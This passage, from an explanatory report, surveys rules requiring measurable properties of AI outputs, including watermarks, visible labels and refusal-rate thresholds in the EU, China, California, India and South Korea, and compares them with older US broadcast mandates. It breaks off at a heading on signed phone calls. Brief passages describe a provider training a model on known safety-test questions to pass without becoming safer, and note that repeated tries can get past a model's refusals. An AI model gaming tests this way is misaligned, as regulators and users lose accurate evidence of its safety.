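# Mandating measurable technical properties of AI outputs

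## What is a measurable output standard for AI?

A growing number of rules set conditions, some of them very concrete, that text, images, audio and video produced by generative AI must meet. In China, a national standard in force since September 2025 requires AI-generated images to carry a visible label in lettering whose height is at least 5% of the image's shortest side (translated into English in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*). *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), a voluntary code for the European Union, requires signatories to put a hidden watermark, a statistical pattern that readers cannot see, into free-form text longer than 200 tokens (words or fragments of words). The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) requires at least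 90% of a system's answers to sampled test questions to be free of 31 listed risks, which range from incitement against the state to invasion of privacy.

Each of these is an output standard, a rule that requires an AI system's outputs to have a testable property. An inspector can measure the label, run a detector on the text or ask the chatbot the questions without needing to know how the company built the system.

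### Why the same prompt can pass once and fail once

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software then draws one using a random number. *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), an explainer by Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives the example of a sentence beginning "The weather today was cold and…". "Overcast" and "grey" are both likely continuations, and the random draw determines which one appears. Every later step depends on that word, so two runs of the same prompt can produce very different text. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. With "greedy decoding", the software always takes the most probable token.

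This variation between outputs hardly matters for a visible label, because ordinary code can stamp the same words at the same size on every image after the model has finished. It matters a great deal for behaviour that comes from the model itself, such as declining a harmful request. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested fairly small models, of 7 to 12 billion parameters, and compared the verdict from a single try at each prompt with that from repeated tries. The two agreed 92.5% of the time overall, 98.7% under greedy decoding and 90.3% at a temperature of 1.0. Those figures may not carry over to larger models, but the underlying problem does. A model that declines a dangerous request nine times in ten will probably pass a single check, but someone who sends the request ten times has about a 65% chance of getting at least one answer, if the tries are independent.

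The result also depends on chance because the tester samples the questions. The Chinese test draws at least 1,000 at random from a larger bank. By binomial arithmetic, a system whose true share of acceptable answers is 89% would reach 90% on a test of 1,000 questions about one time in six, and a system at 91% would fall below 90% about one time in eight. A larger sample reduces this error but does not eliminate it.

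### Design, performance and process

Scholars of regulation classify rules by what they specify. A design standard specifies the technique, such as a particular kind of watermark. A performance standard specifies the result, such as images that a detector can recognise, and lets the company choose how to achieve it. A process rule specifies how the company manages risk, for instance by requiring it to assess dangers, keep records and test before release, but doesn't specify any property of the output.

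*Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003) traces performance standards to the Code of Hammurabi, which required builders to make a house's walls solid. It also uses two versions of a rule about plants beside a railway to show how much the wording matters. One requires the railway to keep the plants from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, and the other requires it to keep them at least three feet from the track. Both set a result, but only the second lets an inspector check compliance by measuring a distance.

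In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for fixed limits. They favour process rules, which they call management-based regulation. They accept that an AI-assisted car brake could be tested in the same way as any other brake, but expect more difficulty with generative models because people use them for almost anything. A presentation by Coglianese puts liability and general duties in a separate category because they target the final harm rather than any one step leading to it.

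An output standard can be a design standard or a performance standard. The EU watermark rule specifies a technique, while the Chinese 90% rule lets the provider choose how to reach the figure. Coglianese and Nash treat the two forms as ends of a spectrum. The 5% label falls in the middle because it describes a result, but so narrowly that the company has almost nothing left to decide.

US policy has long preferred performance standards. *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, in The Regulatory Review, recounts that presidential orders since the early 1990s have told federal agencies to specify results wherever feasible, and that the White House budget office expects companies to find cheaper ways of reaching them. The theory is sensible enough, but Coglianese and Nash looked for systematic studies comparing performance standards with other kinds of rule and found none.

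Real AI rules mix all three kinds. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act sets a performance duty by requiring that outputs carry machine-readable marks and that the marking technology be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. The code that Bontcheva and colleagues drafted turns this duty into a design standard for most images, audio and video, which signatories must mark with both a watermark and signed metadata (information on origin that travels with the file under a cryptographic signature). The code also adds process rules on staff training, documentation and regular testing. A signatory may eventually substitute another technique if it can prove to regulators that the substitute performs at least as well. Coglianese and Nash would call this an equivalency clause, a common way to soften a design standard. Companies that don't sign the code can choose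 their own methods, but the European Commission expects them to demonstrate that those methods are adequate, and national authorities will judge each case.

The Chinese standards are just as mixed. The labelling standard prescribes the exact format of a metadata field, which is a pure design requirement. The safety standard combines its 90% figure with dozens of process rules, including one that bars people who annotate a batch of training data from also reviewing it.

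### The parts of a complete standard

A complete output standard has five parts: a defined property, a test for it, a threshold for passing, a person who must comply, and a sanction for not complying. Existing rules often lack one of these parts.

The Chinese labelling standard fixes one measurable property, the height of the lettering, but it also requires the font to be "clear and distinguishable" without defining those words. A company could set thin, pale letters at exactly 5% and argue that they qualify. Such vague wording leaves the decision to the inspector. According to Coglianese and Nash, officials used to checklists are uneasy with that discretion, and companies fear how officials will use it.

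A precise property is of little use without a common test. Until recognised benchmarks for marking exist, the EU code has signatories test against internal benchmarks and industry best practice. Two providers could then each report that their detectors find 95% of marked texts, even if one tested long, unedited essays and the other tested short, machine-translated passages. Refusal rates are just as sensitive to test conditions. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites experiments in which small changes to a prompt's formatting, with no change in meaning, switched leading models between refusing and complying at rates of 5 to 20%. A 90% threshold is therefore meaningful only if the standard also specifies the questions, the model's settings and the grading method.

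The most conspicuous gap in European rules is the lack of a threshold. The EU code calls for providers to demonstrate "low error rates" but gives no number. Levy and Perl regard this as the central defect of AI regulation generally and contrast it with aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion per hour of operation. They propose that a public authority first set an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of inputs to which it applies, ε. Engineers then test the system from outside and calculate an upper bound on its true failure rate, and the system passes if that bound is below δ. The scheme usefully separates the value judgement about how much failure the public will accept from the measurement of the system. China's safety standard gives a number and a procedure for checking it, so Levy and Perl go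 too far when they write that no major framework sets a quantitative level or a way to verify it.

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains that a general standard leaves out numbers because it covers every industry, and no single performance level would suit them all. It proposes that specialised standards for fields such as clinical decision support supply the figures. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) finds that existing international standards on software testing also tend to specify procedures rather than performance levels. Both works deal mainly with requirements such as accuracy and robustness. The argument against a single level seems weaker for watermarks, because detecting a watermark in a picture is much the same task whether the picture is used in advertising or news.

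Several parties can handle one piece of content, which complicates responsibility. One company trains the model, another builds an app on it, a third may supply the watermark, and a user posts the result on somebody else's platform. EU law divides the main duties between the provider, which makes or markets the AI system, and the deployer, which uses it, for example to publish content. Under the code, a provider that buys its watermark from another company is still responsible for whether the watermark works. The provider must also forbid users to remove metadata marks, which for open-source systems it can do with a note in the documentation, but it is not responsible for whether users obey. A provider may therefore have met all its commitments even if a mark is lost before the content reaches the viewer.

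The two Chinese standards differ in legal force. The labelling standard is a "GB", which Geopolitechs explains is a mandatory national standard with an authority close to that of law, while the safety standard is a "GB/T", which is only recommended. According to an introductory note to its English translation, the safety standard's stricter measures may not be enforceable because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. A recommended standard can still gain force indirectly. This one supports the filing and registration of public AI services, so a poor result could make it harder for a company to file or register its service.

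### How a detector can be wrong

A test for marks can miss marked items or flag unmarked ones, and a standard has to deal with both errors. The true-positive rate is the share of marked items that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of unmarked items that it flags.

Suppose an editor runs 1,000 articles through a detector, and 100 of them carry a watermark. The detector flags 90 of those 100, a true-positive rate of 90%, and 9 of the 900 articles without a watermark, a false-positive rate of 1%. One in eleven flagged articles is therefore a false alarm. If only 10 of the 1,000 articles carried a watermark, a detector with the same rates would flag about 9 of them and about 10 of the others, so more than half of the flagged articles would be false alarms.

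Most watermark detectors calculate a score and flag any text that exceeds a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more marked texts but also wrongly flags more unmarked ones. A rule that limits only one of these error rates is therefore easy to satisfy. For example, a detector that never flags anything has a false-positive rate of zero. The EU code's glossary explains "error rate" as the probability that the detector misclassifies content as AI-generated, which, read literally, covers false positives but not misses. The code requires tests on both marked and other content, so the term is probably meant to cover both errors, but a provider could choose the literal reading because it is easier to satisfy. The Chinese safety standard handles the equivalent problem for refusals better by setting both a minimum refusal rate for questions that a model must decline and a maximum for questions that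 it should answer.

### When the measure becomes the target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. When a number carries a reward or a penalty, people will try to improve the number, including in ways that do nothing for what it was meant to measure. For example, a provider that knows the questions on a safety test can train its model on them and pass without making the model any safer on the questions that real users ask.

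The risk depends on how closely the measured property matches the rule's purpose. Coglianese and Nash distinguish rules that target a final goal, such as clean water, from rules that target a narrower quantity, such as what a factory discharges. They advise regulators to ask early who will collect the data and what incentives to cheat there may be. Narrow targets are easier to check, but also easier to meet without achieving the goal. AI law uses them even outside marking and labelling. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the AI Act's accuracy, robustness and consistency requirements for high-risk systems as proxy metrics for whether a system does what people expect of it.

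Any output standard raises three separate questions, which are whether the property is present when the output leaves the system, whether it lasts once people crop, copy, translate or attack the content, and whether it serves the purpose for which lawmakers wanted it. Three of the four quality requirements in the EU code roughly match these questions. Reliability covers whether a mark can be detected in unaltered content, robustness covers whether the mark survives changes to the content, and effectiveness covers whether people can get a detection result and understand it. For effectiveness, the code sets no numbers and relies on an assessment with users instead. The fourth requirement, interoperability, covers whether detection works across different companies' systems.

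A good answer to one question is weak evidence of a good answer to the others. Anthropic, for example, expects its text watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. Even an intact watermark shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point, because detection cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. That may be enough for a researcher estimating how much AI-assisted text is in circulation, but it is much less useful to a teacher who wants to know who came up with an essay's argument.

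## Which laws now require marks and labels?

The European Union, China, California, India and South Korea now require some AI-generated content to carry a mark that software can read, a label that people can see or hear, or both. China's rules took effect in September 2025 and the other four during 2026. All aim to help people tell synthetic content from other content, but they differ a good deal in how precisely they define what a company must achieve.

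| Rule | What the output must carry | Numbers the rule sets for it | How an inspector checks it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(2), with the code of practice | Machine-readable marks on text, images, audio and video | Text watermarks start at 200 tokens; no detection rate | Provider's detector and the provider's own test results | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
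| EU, Article 50(4) | Label on deep fakes and some published text | None | Judgement of whether the label is clear | Same |
| China, GB 45438-2025 and the labelling measures | Visible or audible label, plus a metadata field | Lettering at 5% of the shortest side; two seconds on video; a fixed audio rhythm | Measuring the label and reading the file | Depends on other laws |
| California, SB 942 | Hidden disclosure in images, video and audio; visible one if the user wants it | None | Provider's own free detector | $5,000 per violation, counted daily |
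| India, 2026 amendment to the IT rules | Label and lasting metadata on realistic audio and visual content | None, after the government dropped a 10% minimum | Judgement of whether the label is prominent | Loss of legal immunity for users' content |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Notice that generative AI made the output | None | Judgement of whether the notice is clear | 30 million won |

### The EU's two duties

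Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video. Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deep fakes, as well as AI-generated text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Deployers can't rely on the provider's hidden mark for this disclosure, because viewers can't see it.

The European Commission (2026) interprets the article in guidelines whose content it approved on 20 July 2026. The Act's definition of "deep fake" covers content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission reads this broadly and counts anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic picture of an invented person can qualify, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. Films, satire and other evidently creative works have a lighter duty, and the disclosure can go where it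 doesn't spoil the work, such as in the credits.

The text rule has a larger exception. A publisher needs no label if the text was reviewed by a person or was under editorial control, and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The Commission treats fact-checking as the minimum and does not accept a spell-check. The rule is therefore hard to test from the output alone, because an article may need a label when an identical one does not, depending on how each was reviewed. The code of practice calls for a written review policy from publishers outside the regulated media, but not for a record of each article's review. An inspector could therefore confirm that a policy exists without knowing whether anyone reviewed a particular article.

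The guidelines treat marking and detection as two separate obligations for providers. A company that watermarks every image but provides no way to detect the watermark is in breach. The four quality requirements (effectiveness, interoperability, robustness and reliability) apply to the whole set of techniques, so a watermark that survives cropping can make up for metadata that cropping removes.

All four requirements apply only "as far as this is technically feasible", and the Act lets providers take account of the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The Commission interprets feasibility objectively, by what current technology allows, so a small company isn't excused because it lacks engineers. But no company has to adopt a technique that is not yet developed or on the market. The state of the art means what the field accepts as good practice, which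 excludes experimental research, and providers have to keep up as it advances.

This reading ties the legal minimum to what the industry already does. If every company's text watermark fails after a thorough paraphrase, a regulator will struggle to show that any one company fell short. A provider whose mark is clearly worse than its competitors' is easier to fault, but the regulator needs comparable figures to show the difference.

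The guidelines also exclude a good deal of output from the marking duty:

- source code, including the comments in it
- single words, image captions and similar short items
- messages that pass only between machines
- some technical documents that stay inside a company
- live content in games and virtual reality that nobody records, where marking isn't feasible and users know that AI made it

The Act exempts standard editing. The Commission counts spelling correction and AI translation as standard editing, but not summaries or substantial paraphrases, which need a mark. Exempting translation is a little awkward because the code lists rounds of translation among the alterations that a watermark should survive.

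The legal status of the guidelines took some months to settle. Under the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they apply only after formal adoption in all languages. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, offers translations and describes the guidelines as adopted, but gives no separate date for their adoption.

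### Dates and fines

Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers of generative systems already on the EU market until 2 December to meet the marking and detection duty. Newer systems had to comply from the start, and deployers got no extension for their labels. Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the Council approved the amending law on 29 June, so providers couldn't be sure of the extra four months until about five weeks before the original deadline. AI content generated before 2 August needs no mark, but text generated before then needs a label if it is first published after that date.

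A company that breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the lower of the two applies, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million faces at most €300,000. A higher maximum of €35 million or 7% applies to a separate ban on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, which also began on 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

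### What the code of practice adds

The code of practice appeared on 10 June 2026. The European Commission formally judged it adequate on 8 July, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day. The Commission reports that 266 organisations had signed by 18 November, 103 of them for the part on providers. Those 103 include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

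Although the code is voluntary, it works as the default standard. Signing it does not prove compliance, but authorities will focus on whether a signatory has kept its commitments, and may reduce a fine if it has. Companies that rely on their own methods may receive more requests for information, and the European Commission suggests that they compare those methods with the code measure by measure.

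The drafters chose both signed metadata and a watermark for most media because no single technique yet meets all four requirements. Bontcheva and colleagues apply the same rule to text inside a file such as a PDF or Word document. Text in a chat window or on a web page can't carry metadata, so it has only the watermark. A provider may also log its outputs, or store compact "fingerprints" of them to compare with suspect files later, but neither is enough without marks.

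The 200-token minimum for text watermarks determines which texts the rule covers. The drafters judged that current techniques reach a basic level of reliability at about that length, and they expect the minimum to fall as methods improve. The code does not specify how often a detector must recognise watermarked texts above the minimum.

Each signatory must offer a free detector for its own marks. Services with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who send very large numbers of requests, but not regulators, journalists, researchers or civil society groups. The public must be able to use the detector for any content it may see. However, a signatory may limit its detector for text watermarks to verified experts until the technology improves, because these watermarks are less reliable and may give misleading results.

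The exception is hard to reconcile with Article 50(5), which requires that people receive the information clearly, at the latest when they first encounter the content. Under the guidelines, "first exposure" to a marked item happens when somebody decides to check it and opens a detector, so it never happens for someone without access to one. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026), a blog post by a documentation engineer, calls the result "Machine-Only Transparency". In *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist formerly at OpenAI, said he was "gratified" to see the law pass but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools. The drafters have a reason for the restriction, since a teacher who trusts a weak detector may accuse an innocent student. They made it temporary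 but gave no end date.

Separate detectors create another difficulty. Someone with a picture of unknown origin may have to try one company's tool after another. Signed metadata already has shared standards, but watermarks don't, so signatories have until 2 February 2027 to connect their watermark detectors in at least one of these ways:

- a common access method that sends a query to the right detector
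- a public "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use
- a detector that several companies run together
- another arrangement that works comparably well

### No pass mark for detection

The code requires signatories to measure how accurately the detector works on unaltered content of varying length, size and subject, using both their own marked outputs and other material. They must repeat the measurements after ordinary changes such as compression, screenshots, cropping, paraphrasing, and printing followed by scanning. They must also consider deliberate attempts to remove a mark or copy it onto something else.

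But the code sets no numerical threshold for any of these measurements, including how much accuracy a detector may lose after editing, and for now each signatory can test against its own benchmarks. A company whose detector found 60% of its paraphrased texts could report that figure and argue that nobody can do better. An authority that disagreed would have no threshold in the code to cite.

A level that suits images would probably be too strict for short text, and a figure chosen in June 2026 could soon be out of date. A figure built around today's watermarks could also hinder the better techniques that the code lets companies substitute. These are good reasons to set separate figures for each medium and revise them regularly, but much weaker reasons to set none.

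The code's rules for visible labels are almost as open. The label must include the letters "AI", or the equivalent where national law requires another language, and the EU offers free icons that add "generated" or "modified". Signatories may choose the size, colour and typeface as long as people can notice and read the label. The drafters set no minimum height, though it would have been easy to measure, because they wanted one rule to work for a phone screen, a cinema and a printed page.

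### Enforcement since 2 December

As of 5 December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a fine for missing marks, but the grace period ended only three days earlier. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and would bring cases about them. National market surveillance authorities handle most other systems. Anyone can file a complaint.

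Some national authorities were slow to form. Only eight member states had notified their contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese business news report. *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Poland's AI office began work on 28 October and describes it as the first fully established national AI enforcement body in the EU. According to the same article, common European standards for marking and detection are still in preparation.

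The first disputes may well concern text. In August, as 高 reports, OpenAI described using signed metadata and a watermark called SynthID, which it had extended to audio. It planned to cover text and other media as standards matured. The Act makes no general exception for text in the meantime, so a provider that still left long chat replies unmarked after 2 December would have to argue that marking them was not technically feasible. That would be difficult for a provider that had signed a code requiring such marks.

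### China measures the label

China's labelling measures and the mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 both took effect on 1 September 2025. The standard contains the 5% rule for lettering on images, which works out at 54 pixels for a 1,920 by 1,080 picture. The same proportion applies to video, where the label must also appear at the start for at least two seconds at normal speed. Labels must combine "AI", or the Chinese for it, with a term meaning "generated" or "synthesised".

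Audio can carry a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". A listener who doesn't know Morse learns little from the rhythm, but an inspector can check it quickly. Text needs a written notice or a superscript mark at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in between, and the standard sets no minimum size for this label.

Each file must also contain a hidden label, a metadata field named "AIGC". Its entries record whether the content is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated, which producer and distributor handled it, and the reference number each assigned to it. Two reserved entries can hold security information that protects the label. Any program that can read the format can check that the entries are present, but checking that they are true takes more work.

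Platforms must read this metadata field and add their own notice. If the metadata is missing, a platform must label the content as possibly AI-generated when the uploader declares that it is AI-generated, and as suspected AI-generated when the platform finds other traces of AI. A user may ask a provider for a copy without the visible label. The provider may agree if it explains the user's responsibility for labelling and keeps a record for at least six months.

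China encourages watermarks in the content itself but does not require them. The mark it does require has an exact format but sits in the metadata, the part of a file most easily lost. A Chinese provider can therefore be sure that it complied when the file left its system, even if the mark disappears at the next upload. The EU code requires the more durable watermark in the content but does not specify how well it must work, so European providers have to aim for a mark that lasts without knowing what result would be good enough.

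### California leaves out text

California's SB 942, the AI Transparency Act, applies to companies whose publicly accessible generative systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users. A second law, AB 853, delayed SB 942's start from January to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 took effect. Both laws deal with images, video and audio, so they don't cover chatbots that produce only text.

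A covered provider must put a hidden, or "latent", disclosure in its output. As far as is feasible and reasonable, this must convey the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The provider must also let users add a visible disclosure. Both kinds must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. The statute does not define how much effort counts as extraordinary, or whose, although a specialist may be able to remove in a few minutes a mark that a casual user cannot.

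SB 942 contains a test of sorts. Each provider must run a free public detector that can detect its hidden disclosures, so an inspector can upload a file and check the result. But the provider designs both the disclosure and the detector, and the law sets no error rate for either, so a successful upload shows little more than that the two work together on that file.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately. A violation lasting a year would therefore cost about $1.8 million, much less than the EU maximum for a large company. Providers must also require businesses that license their models to keep the disclosure function working, and must revoke a licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled it, a deadline far more exact than any requirement the law sets for the mark.

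AB 853 extends the requirements to more companies in two stages. From 1 January 2027, social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users must check for provenance data that follows recognised standards, tell users when they find it and let users inspect it. As far as technically feasible, they may not knowingly remove it. Sites that host AI models for others may not knowingly offer a system that lacks the required disclosures. From 1 January 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and recorders sold in the state must give users the option of embedding a hidden disclosure, and must switch it on by default. The camera rule helps identify real photographs instead of AI outputs, so a photograph with a trustworthy record of its capture doesn't need to be checked with an AI detector.

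### India dropped its number

In October 2025 India's government proposed that labels on synthetic content should cover at least 10% of the visible area, or the first 10% of an audio clip. A label across the full width of a 1,920-by-1,080-pixel picture would have to be at least 108 pixels high. A three-minute song would have to begin with 18 seconds of disclosure. Technology companies objected that the requirement was rigid and intrusive.

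The final rules, in force since 20 February 2026, omit the 10% minimum and require a prominent label that people can easily notice, or a prominent spoken notice at the start of audio. They also require permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism with a unique identifier, to the extent technically feasible. Platforms must not let users remove the labels or the provenance data. Large social media platforms must ask uploaders whether content is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer. A platform that knowingly fails to meet these duties can lose its immunity from liability for what users post, which may be a stronger deterrent than a fixed fine.

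The dropped 10% figure was a poor measure of whether people notice a label, since a pale band of that size could attract less attention than two bold words in a corner of the picture. But it was easy to check, while the word that replaced it, "prominent", leaves each platform to guess what a regulator or court will accept.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is less specific still. Companies must tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI, indicate that AI made the output, and give a clear notice when sound, images or video could be mistaken for real. The implementing decree allows a machine-readable mark for ordinary output if the company also tells the user at least once in text or speech. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government said it would impose none for at least a year.

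### Where lawmakers set numbers

The numbers in these five regimes cover letter height, seconds on a screen, text length, the size of a company's audience and the days allowed for a task. An official can check any of them with simple tools and get the same answer as the company. None of the regimes sets a number for how often a watermark must survive editing or how often a detector may be wrong. The European, Californian and Indian rules instead use the phrase "technically feasible".

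Laws seem to set a number only for properties that are easy to measure, but ease of measurement isn't sufficient. India dropped a required label size that anybody could have checked, and the EU never set one. The objection in both cases was that a single size would not suit every kind of content. For watermarks, the measurement itself must first be defined, because a detection rate means nothing without a specified false-positive rate, sample of content and list of edits.

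The EU has come closest to doing that work. Its code already lists the alterations and requires providers to measure errors on marked and unmarked content. Under the code, the AI Office is also expected to endorse common benchmarks, which would let authorities compare companies' results and judge from evidence what is technically feasible. A benchmark would not itself set a minimum score, and neither the Act nor the code commits anyone to setting one.

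## How did mandated signals and marks fare before AI?

For decades, US lawmakers and regulators have required measurable signals and marks in broadcasts, phone calls and manufactured goods. Six of those mandates are similar enough to the new AI rules to be worth comparing. Two of them, the rules on loud advertisements and captions, require broadcasts to have a certain quality. The other four, which cover the V-chip, the broadcast flag, caller-ID signatures and microstamped cartridges, depend on a mark that someone else has to read.

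### Loud advertisements

In 2010 Congress responded to complaints about loud television advertisements by passing the Commercial Advertisement Loudness Mitigation (CALM) Act. The act required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting and telephone networks, to make an existing industry standard compulsory. That standard, A/85, comes from the Advanced Television Systems Committee. Since December 2012, the average loudness of an advertisement has not been allowed to exceed that of the programming around it.

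A/85 uses a measure that the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, defines in its recommendation BS.1770. A meter first filters the sound to approximate how sensitive the ear is to different pitches. It then calculates the average power of each audio channel, adds the channels together with fixed weights and converts the total to a logarithmic scale:

L = −0.691 + 10 log₁₀(Σ Gᵢzᵢ)

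Here zᵢ is the average power of channel i after filtering, and Gᵢ is the weight of that channel. The result is in LKFS, and a difference of one LKFS is one decibel. A/85 recommends a target of −24 LKFS for material without its own loudness setting. Two engineers who measure the same recording with compliant meters should get practically the same number.

Only broadcasters and pay-TV companies have to comply, and most of the work is automatic. A station counts as compliant for advertisements it inserts itself if it shows that it routinely uses suitable equipment, maintains it and keeps the records. For advertisements in programming from a supplier, it can rely on the supplier's certificate, with periodic checks. If the FCC sees a pattern of complaints, it notifies the station, which has 30 days to carry out a 24-hour spot check.

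Complaints about loud commercials fell significantly in the first years of the rules, according to the FCC's *Updates to the Commission's Rules Implementing the Commercial Advertisement Loudness Mitigation* (2025), a notice that opened a review of the rules. They later rose, from about 750 in 2022 and 825 in 2023 to at least 1,700 in 2024. Those totals include only complaints that appear to concern broadcast, cable or satellite television. The rules don't cover streaming services, though viewers complain about them too.

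The industry disputes the increase. In Communications Daily's *Industry Groups Say FCC Can't Tighten CALM Act Rules* (2025), the cable industry's trade association called the FCC's figure "dramatically out of sync" with the few complaints its members had received. The broadcasters' association asked for the underlying records to find out how many of the complaints concerned broadcast stations. Complaints are a weak measure of loudness, since their number also depends on how annoyed people are and how easily they can find the form. Measurements would be better evidence. The rules provide for some periodic testing of advertisements included in other companies' programming, but the FCC can trigger a 24-hour check only after a pattern of complaints, and it has declined to say how many complaints make a pattern.

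The FCC also relays anecdotal reports that some advertisers open with a very loud burst and then turn the sound down. The formula lets a 30-second advertisement run six decibels above its permitted average for the first five seconds, as long as it stays about four decibels below that average for the other 25. The advertisement complies even if the opening makes viewers reach for the remote control. The 2013 version of A/85 closed a similar loophole by excluding complete silence from the average, but very quiet passages still count. The Act makes such loopholes fairly simple to fix, because it requires the FCC to adopt any successor to the standard.

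### Captions without a pass mark

There is no meter for caption quality as there is for loudness. Groups representing deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers petitioned the FCC for quality standards in 2004, and the FCC adopted standards in 2014. These require captions to be accurate, to keep time with the sound, to run for the whole programme, and to avoid blocking other important information on the screen.

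To count as accurate, captions must give every word of dialogue in the right order, properly spelled and without paraphrase, according to *FCC Adopts Closed Caption Quality Standards*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. But the National Association of the Deaf quotes a qualification that captions must do so "to the fullest extent possible" for the type of programming. A viewer who finds ten mistakes in a live news bulletin can't tell from this wording whether the station broke the rule.

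The petitioners had wanted numerical accuracy standards. Browne, Silverman and Guyton (2014), lawyers writing just before the vote, describe proposals for accuracy thresholds that included 100% for captions prepared in advance. The FCC postponed the decision without rejecting the idea. Next TV's *FCC Votes to Improve Closed Captions* reports that the FCC issued a further notice with the rules, asking whether quantitative standards were needed as well and who should be responsible for accuracy.

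The variety of programming helps explain the hesitation, since a captioner can correct a recorded drama before broadcast but has only a few seconds to type a live interview. A simple error count also ignores how serious each mistake is. At 150 words a minute, a half-hour bulletin contains 4,500 words, so a 98% threshold would allow 90 wrong ones. Omitting "not" from "do not evacuate" would barely change the score but would reverse the instruction. A useful threshold would need a method for weighting mistakes and a separate figure for live broadcasts.

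The FCC was more exact about working methods. Some stations make captions from the script in the newsroom computer, which fails whenever a presenter improvises. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Issues Closed Captioning Quality Standards for Television Programs* (2014), stations using this technique had to script more of their broadcasts, add on-screen text where the script ran out and report jointly on the results after a year. Distributors also had to keep records of how they monitored and maintained their equipment. An inspector can check compliance with these process rules from the files, but compliance doesn't produce an accuracy score that can be compared from year to year, so it is difficult to say how much the captions improved.

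### The V-chip and the broadcast flag

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required new television sets to contain a V-chip, which reads a rating code sent with the programme. A parent enters a password and chooses which ratings to allow, and the set blocks everything else (Congressional Research Service, 2007). Networks rate their own programmes, so a test can easily confirm that the code is present and that the set obeys it, but not that the rating is fair.

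The networks sent the codes, and nearly all sets made after December 1999 had the V-chip, but few parents used it. In a survey by the Kaiser Family Foundation (2001), 40% of parents owned a set with a V-chip, and only 17% of those owners, or 7% of all parents, used it to block programmes with sexual or violent content. Use was low even though four in five parents said they worried that their children saw too much sex and violence on television, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *TV, kids, V-chips*.

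Ignorance seems to explain much of the low use of the V-chip. Next TV's *Ratings top V-chips as screens* reports that 53% of the parents who owned a V-chip set did not know it. If everyone who used the chip knew about it, roughly a third of the owners who knew they had one were using it, far more than 7%. The chip also took some effort to set up, because it blocked nothing until a parent programmed it. The ratings did better, and more than half of all parents had used them to decide what their children could watch. A parent can read a rating on the screen without knowing that the chip exists.

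The broadcast flag removed the viewer's choice by adding a digital code to a television broadcast that instructed receivers not to redistribute the programme, for instance over the internet. The FCC adopted the rule in 2003 at the urging of film companies, which feared for their high-definition films. Because the flag did not lock anything, it could work only if every receiver was built to follow it. The FCC therefore required all devices that handled digital television and were sold after 1 July 2005 to follow the flag, and by August 2004 it had approved thirteen technologies for the purpose, as the Federalist Society recounts.

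Even if every device had followed the FCC's broadcast flag rule, a determined viewer could still have made a copy without the flag. A television's analogue output carries the picture and sound but not the digital code, so the viewer could record from it and digitise the recording. Similar copying can remove marks from AI outputs. Mondaq's *Court Refuses to Salute FCC's Broadcast Flag* notes that technology and consumer groups questioned whether the rule was necessary or effective, and what side effects it would have.

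The flag was never tested in practice, because a federal appeals court struck down the rule in May 2005, eight weeks before the deadline. In American Library Association v. FCC, the court did not consider whether the flag would have worked. It held that Congress had given the FCC power over receivers only during a broadcast, while the flag affected them only after the transmission was complete. The court also noted, in the opinion published by FindLaw, that the FCC had cited no specific provision giving it such authority. The Senate Commerce Committee later held a hearing on whether to give the FCC this power. According to the chairman's opening remarks in the hearing record, manufacturers had already begun to develop compliant devices.

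The case shows that a mandate's effect depends heavily on its legal reach. A regulator may have full authority over the company that attaches a mark but none over the company whose equipment has to read it. California's AB 853 deals with this by placing duties directly on large platforms from 2027, whereas the EU code binds only companies that sign it.

### Signed phone calls

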